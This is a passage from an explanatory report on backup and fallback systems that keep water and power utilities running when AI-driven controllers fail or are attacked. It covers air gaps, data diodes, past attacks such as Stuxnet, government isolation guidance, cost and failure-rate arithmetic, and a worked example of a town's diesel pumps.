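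Digital devices can also test themselves. Campbell lists this, along with settings that don't drift, among their advantages over older equipment. If self-tests immediately revealed four out of five faults that would otherwise stay hidden, λ in the testing formula would fall from 0.05 to 0.01. With a yearly test, the controller would then be broken about 0.5% of the time instead of 2.5%.

Complete testing, however, can show only that the controller meets its requirements, not that the requirements are right. A different team could therefore write the backup's requirements, starting from the harm the backup has to prevent. The backup also needs its own sensors, since even a fully tested program will make the wrong decision if it shares a faulty water gauge with the main system.

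The best fallback depends on what is likely to stop the main system. A small digital controller is good protection against a bad update, a lost supplier or a faulty AI model. Mechanical controls are better after an electromagnetic pulse, or when factories can no longer make spare chips, provided that local people can repair them. A town's most important pumps could have a small controller for the first hours and a manual starter for the months afterwards.

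### What would it cost?

Good cost figures are hard to find. The US pilot's $11.5 million and the roughly $30 million that Denkenberger and colleagues proposed for global preparations were mostly for research and planning, not for equipment at each utility. Campbell says diverse systems are expensive enough to discourage nuclear plants from replacing obsolete controls, but gives no amounts. If Campbell is right, a strict rule on backups could reduce safety as well as raise costs, because ageing equipment could stay in service longer.

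An operator can still calculate the most a low-tech fallback is worth. In the example above, replacing the AI fallback with a manual one that staff test yearly lowers the chance of losing both systems from 1 in 980 to 1 in 5,800. If an emergency that could cause this happens once in ten years, and losing both would cost the region $1 billion, the manual fallback is worth about $85,000 a year. That would pay for two people to test 200 valves every year, which might take 200 hours of work in total, but not for a new $5 million control panel that lasts 20 years, which would cost $250,000 a year before interest.

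A rare catastrophe can change the answer. Suppose an event that is certain to stop the main system happens once in 1,000 years on average, and that losing the fallback as well would again cost $1 billion. The manual fallback fails about 17 percentage points less often than the AI one, so it is worth another $170,000 a year, twice its value in all the ordinary emergencies. The two amounts together would just about justify the panel. But nobody knows whether the right figure is once in 1,000 years or once in 10,000, so the decision about an expensive new fallback may rest on a guess, while the decision to keep and test an existing one usually doesn't.

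These sums also assume that the utility is choosing between two fallbacks, not between AI and safety. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) counts the benefit of AI as its gains minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. By that count, countries that prepare for repeated AI accidents could do better than countries that merely adopt AI first. Jackson supports this argument with scenarios rather than measurements, but it treats a fallback as part of the expense of using AI well. A utility that saved $2 million a year with AI could spend $85,000 of it on valves and keep most of the gain.

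A utility may not want to test its fallback, because it pays for the tests while the whole region bears most of the harm from a disaster. The US pilot let companies choose whether to take part. PCAST wants the federal government to work with the local commissions that oversee water and electricity companies, so that the companies make the investments they need. A commission could let a utility recover the cost of a manual fallback through customers' bills, provided the utility delivers the minimum service without the AI in a yearly test.

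## Does disconnecting a fallback from networks keep it independent?

A manual starter protects a town's water pumps from faulty software only if the software can't also control the starter. Operators can keep the software away from the starter with an air gap, which means the fallback has no network connection to the outside. They can also use a link that lets data out but not in, or keep the fallback connected and unplug it in an emergency.

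| Arrangement | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Never connected | Remote commands, remote attacks and automatic updates | Anything people carry in, such as laptops, memory sticks and spare parts |
| One-way link that only sends data out | Remote commands and attacks over that link | Anything people carry in, and any other link |
| Connected, but able to disconnect | New remote attacks, once staff have disconnected it | Everything before then, including software that attackers have already planted |

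Engineers can make a link one-way with a data diode, which can have a light source on one side and only a light sensor on the other. No software setting can make the sensor send light back. But *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, guidance the UK National Cyber Security Centre wrote with seven other agencies, warns that a diode controls only the direction of the data. If a utility uses one to send weather forecasts to its fallback, a malicious file can get in through the same link.

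A fallback system that staff can disconnect from a network may still depend on something on that network. For example, a pump controller that checks passwords with an office server may lock everyone out once staff disconnect it.

### Disconnected doesn't mean low-tech

An air-gapped spare computer still shares the main system's flaws if both run the same AI model. A simple relay that controls a pump has no software to attack, but if a remote switch operates the relay, anyone who controls that switch can turn the pump on or off.

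| | Connected | Disconnected |
|---|---|---|
| Low-tech | A relay that a remote switch operates | A hand valve |
| High-tech | A controller that uses an AI model in the cloud | A spare computer with a copy of the main system's model |

Suppose β between a main controller and its backup is 0.20. Bad commands, bad updates and attacks that arrive over the network account for 0.12 of this, and flaws in their shared software account for the other 0.08. Disconnecting the backup lowers β to 0.08, while giving it different software but leaving it connected lowers β to 0.12. A utility has to do both to remove both causes, and a flood could still stop the two controllers together.

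### How attacks have reached isolated equipment

The evidence on how isolation fails comes from attacks on conventional control systems, not AI. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025). The computers connected to the centrifuges' controls had an air gap. In iTnews' *Stuxnet dissected*, Hogan, an analyst at the security company Symantec, guesses that Stuxnet crossed it after someone persuaded a worker to bring in data on an infected device, such as a memory stick.

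Once inside, Stuxnet looked for the Windows computers that engineers use to program industrial controllers. Most of these weren't on a network, so it could also travel on removable drives. Falliere, O Murchu and Chien explain in *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011) that it was built to reprogram the controllers and hide the changes from the equipment's operators. Operators who trusted their screens would have had no reason to switch to a fallback.

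In 2017, attackers targeted the safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant. These controllers are the last automatic protection and shut a process down when it becomes dangerous. The attackers reached them through a workstation that engineers used to program them. An error made some of the controllers shut the plant down safely, which led to the attack's discovery. Without that error, the plant could have kept running with safety controllers that no longer protected it.

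Both attacks used the computers that engineers need to set up and maintain controllers. The UK National Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that an infected laptop can spread malicious software through a production network. They also describe a contractor who connects remotely to service one device and can reach every other device on the network. If the same contractor services the main system and its fallback with one laptop, the laptop can carry malicious software between them even if no network connects them. The utility could instead service the fallback with a dedicated laptop that never leaves the building.

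Staff can also carry a bad update across an air gap. Updating the fallback a month after the main system gives faults time to show up. This delay would have kept CrowdStrike's faulty update off a standby computer, but it wouldn't help with a defect that takes longer than a month to cause visible harm. It also leaves known security flaws unpatched for longer, though this matters less on a computer that attackers can't easily reach.

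Spare parts can create a shared weakness too. If a company keeps one spare controller for its main pump and its backup, and a power surge destroys the controllers in both, it can repair only one pump. A second spare might not help if it comes from the same faulty batch.

### How many isolated systems are really isolated?

No recent survey seems to measure how often supposedly isolated systems turn out to be connected. In a trade report reposted on longform.social, Winebrenner of the security company Elisity says most operators can't list all the outside companies connected to their systems. That may be true, but Elisity has an interest in making the claim.

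Counts of hacked equipment are firmer but narrower evidence. In late 2023, attackers linked to Iran broke into at least 75 controllers of one make in the United States, at least 34 of them at water and wastewater sites. These figures come from a US government advisory cited in Hammer's personal blog post, *The Password Was Still the Factory Default*. They show that many controllers were reachable, but not how many of the owners thought they were unreachable.

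Even a small chance of an unrecorded connection adds up across many sites. If a utility has 30 sites, and each independently has a 2% chance of one, the probability that at least one site is connected is

1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45%

The utility can scan its own internet addresses for exposed equipment. But a scan may miss a radio link or a mobile modem that a supplier built into a pump, so someone also has to open the cabinets and trace the cables. At one Polish wind farm in 2025, a second cable connected a router to a network that attackers had already entered.

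### Three months alone

Governments now advise essential services to prepare for long periods without outside connections.

| Guidance | How long to operate in isolation | Main recovery steps |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, 2025 | Three months | Rebuild completely from tested offline backups, with spare equipment already in place |
| Canada, 2026 | Up to three months | Rebuild from offline copies and check systems before reconnecting them |
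| United States, May 2026 | Weeks to months | Keep documents and backups; practise replacing systems and operating manually |
| Joint guidance, July 2026 | "An extended period" | Mostly covers isolation; keep a tested plan with a printed copy |

The Australian programme is called CI (critical infrastructure) Fortify, and CISA launched its own version under the same name. CISA tells operators to assume that outside connections will be unreliable and that attackers already have some access to their equipment, according to a law firm's summary, Crowell & Moring's *CISA’s “CI Fortify” Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026). Disconnecting doesn't remove software that attackers have already planted, and the Australian guidance warns that such software may act after isolation, so the advice combines isolation with rebuilding.

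The Canadian programme is partly a response to the threat of AI-assisted attacks. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Critical Infrastructure Resilience and Escalated Threat Navigation (CIREN) initiative* says AI can increase the scale, speed and impact of attacks by automating the search for flaws. It also criticises traditional continuity plans for assuming that disruptions will be short.

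Three months is a reasonable target. Ukraine's electricity companies still had limited capability two months after the 2015 attack, and Asahi expected to need about four months to restore its logistics. But the agencies offer no figures on how many operators could last that long.

The joint guidance, Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), lists six steps:

1. Identify the systems a critical service needs.
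2. Identify the customers that most depend on it, and set a service target for them.
3. Group equipment by importance and by how far the company trusts it.
4. Map every connection.
5. Build physical separation and points where staff can disconnect.
6. Write and test an isolation plan.

In one example, a fictional electricity transmission company disconnects in five stages. It first blocks remote workers, then access from its own offices, then every link between office and operational networks. It then cuts less important links with other operators, and finally all remaining links. Disconnecting in stages lets the company act early without stopping all its business, but an attack could spread faster than managers move through the stages, so they have to choose the trigger for each stage beforehand.

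The agencies recommend testing the isolation of all vital systems, because testing only some may miss dependencies. If a company disconnects its pumps but leaves its alarms connected, it won't learn whether the pumps can run without alarms that rely on an office server.

Complete physical isolation may not be possible for a company with many distant sites. WaterISAC, which shares security information among water companies, says in *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* (2026) that this is true of many utilities. The guidance from CISA and its partners lets such companies encrypt their messages and send them over a phone company's network. Encryption can stop an attacker from reading or secretly changing the messages, but it can't keep them flowing if the network fails. Encrypting two links on the same network therefore doesn't make them any more independent in an outage like those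 at Optus and Telstra.

None of this guidance is binding by itself, but the law firm Crowell & Moring expects regulators, insurers and courts to use CISA's advice when they judge a company after an incident. That prediction is plausible, though the firm sells advice on the subject and so has reason to stress the risk.

### A day without the internet

Small utilities may find even the planning difficult. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, launched a volunteer project for them on 3 September 2026. The institute's *Fragile Foundations Sprint* (2026) focuses on "cyber-poor" operators, which lack the incentives, information or resources to defend themselves. They provide services people need to stay alive and safe, including electricity, water, medical care and food.

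Five working groups are studying equipment suppliers, practical guidance, unconventional defences, policy, and the consequences of failures. The project is due to run until 10 December and then publish its findings.

The guidance group suggests that the best advice for some operators may be to run a "Day Without Internet" drill, in which staff do the work manually. It expects to recommend better engineering, less complexity or fewer connections more often than extra security products. This approach suits a small water company, which could probably run a drill more easily than it could run a security department.

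A one-day drill can find only the dependencies that matter within a day. For example, many Windows networks by default refuse logins when computers' clocks differ by more than five minutes. An ordinary quartz clock can gain or lose about 1.7 seconds a day, so two clocks that drift in opposite directions differ by about 3.5 seconds after a day and by more than five minutes after 90 days. Staff could pass every one-day drill and still lose access to their computers near the end of a three-month disconnection. A company could look for such problems by setting the clocks wrong on a test system and by asking suppliers how often their software has to contact a licence server.

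### What disconnection costs

Hammer says connecting equipment to networks saves utilities site visits and lets two people run a plant that used to need six. A plant that disconnected might need four more people. Repairs may also take longer, because a supplier that normally fixes faults remotely would have to send someone.

The joint guidance warns that isolated systems miss security updates and that outsiders can see less of what is happening. Staff also rely more on memory sticks to move data, and the machines that scan those sticks for malware may become outdated. AI makes missed updates more serious. In POWER's *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover*, Siemens Energy executive Leo Simonovich says AI can find and exploit flaws within 15 minutes, and wants companies to install updates faster. A computer isolated for three months is most exposed when it reconnects, because it still has the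 flaws found in that time, whereas a hand valve has no software to update.

An isolated AI model also works with old data. If a town's water demand drifts randomly by about 1% a day, a forecast that nobody updates will typically be wrong by about 9.5% after 90 days. Local flow meters could keep the model up to date without an outside connection, but they couldn't replace a weather forecast.

Losing remote monitoring can cancel the benefit of an air gap. The chance that a backup fails when the main system does is β + (1 − β)u, where u is the chance that it is already broken. Suppose monitoring immediately reveals four out of five hidden faults, and disconnecting the backup lowers β from 0.05 to 0.01:

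| Backup | β | u | Chance that it fails when needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected and monitored, tested yearly | 0.05 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Air gap, tested every three years | 0.01 | 7% | 7.9% |
| Air gap, tested yearly | 0.01 | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| One-way link and monitored, tested yearly | 0.01 | 0.5% | 1.5% |

*All the inputs are illustrative, with the same rate of hidden faults as in the earlier valve example.*

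An air-gapped backup that is rarely tested does worse here than one with an ordinary connection. A backup with a one-way link, or data diode, does best because control room staff can see a fault but nobody can use the link to send a command. The UK National Cyber Security Centre and its partners say operators may be able to keep such links running while they isolate the rest of a site. A diode would be wasted on a hand pump, which produces no data, but it could be a good choice for a small digital backup.

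### How an isolated fallback learns that it is needed

The safest signal for starting a fallback is often a physical change that the fallback can measure itself, as a governor measures a turbine's speed. In a water tower, a float switch can start a backup pump when the level falls too low. The switch works whether the main pump has lost power, lost its network or received a bad command from an AI model. If the tower holds six hours of water and the switch is set halfway up, staff have three hours to act if the backup doesn't start. A false start would only fill the tower to its overflow pipe.

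However, a float switch can't detect whether the water is safe to drink. Someone would need to test the water or install a separate chlorine meter with its own alarm.

Engineers can also have the fallback start when a regular pulse from the main system stops. This detects a crash or a cut cable, but a system can keep sending the pulse while it makes bad decisions. In 2003, FirstEnergy's screens didn't show that the alarm program had stalled. The pulse also needs a connection, although a pair of wires that can only be on or off can't carry malicious software. The float switch should be able to start the pump even if the pulse continues.

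People can start a fallback when no sensor recognises the problem, provided they hear about it. CISA wants operators to set up backup channels for official warnings, and Canada's guidance recommends deciding in advance who may order isolation. Regular inspections are a slower alternative that needs no network. If someone reads a gauge on the tower every four hours and needs an hour to start the pump, a failure goes uncorrected for at most five hours, which is just short enough for a tower that holds six hours of water. The gauge has to be separate from the AI's sensors, because the AI's screen might wrongly show a full tower.

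### One town's water pumps

During the attacks of November 2023, hackers took over a controller at a pumping station outside Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. According to Commonplace's *America's Glaring Infrastructure Vulnerability*, the town has 9,200 people and the damage was mostly vandalism. Hammer reports that operators took the controller offline and ran the station by hand. This is encouraging evidence for manual operation, but it covers only one station and one type of failure.

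Three months would be harder. In the earlier example of a town of 100,000 people, an AI model runs the main electric pumps. The fallback is a diesel pump that staff can start by hand, and it provides 30 litres per person a day, a fifth of the normal supply.

| Dependency | What could tie the fallback to the main system | What the town could do |
|---|---|---|
| Power | The diesel pump's starter takes electricity from the main control cabinet | Give it its own starter battery |
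| Timing signals | Its controller gets the time from the office network | Use a local clock, or controls that don't need one |
| Communications | Staff phones and pump sensors use the same phone company | Keep radios and agree on meeting times |
| Software | Both controllers get the same updates from the same laptop | Use a different design and a separate laptop |
| Data | Both rely on one water-level sensor | Add a float switch and a gauge that staff can read |
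| People | Nobody but the AI supplier knows how to run the pumps, or staff have also promised to help another town | Name trained staff and practise with them |
| Fuel | The fuel supplier needs the internet to take orders | Fill a tank and arrange priority deliveries by another route |
| Suppliers | Both systems need the same spare parts, chlorine deliveries or online licence | Stock separate parts and chlorine, and buy software that works offline |

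*The examples are illustrative.*

The town can then work out how long its diesel and chlorine would last. Lifting 3,000 cubic metres of water a day by 50 metres would take roughly 160 litres of diesel a day, or about 14,000 litres over 90 days. Pumping the full normal supply for the same period would take about 71,000 litres. At a typical dose of 2 milligrams per litre, treating the 3,000 cubic metres would take 6 kilograms of chlorine a day, or 540 kilograms over 90 days. Liquid chlorine solution weakens in storage, so the town would need to replace its stock periodically.

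The fallback lasts only until its first essential resource runs out. The town has 1,600 litres of diesel, enough for ten days, and 180 kilograms of chlorine, enough for 30. But its two trained operators can alternate 12-hour shifts for only a week, so the fallback lasts seven days. Training three more people would extend that to ten days, and a larger fuel tank would help only after they were trained.
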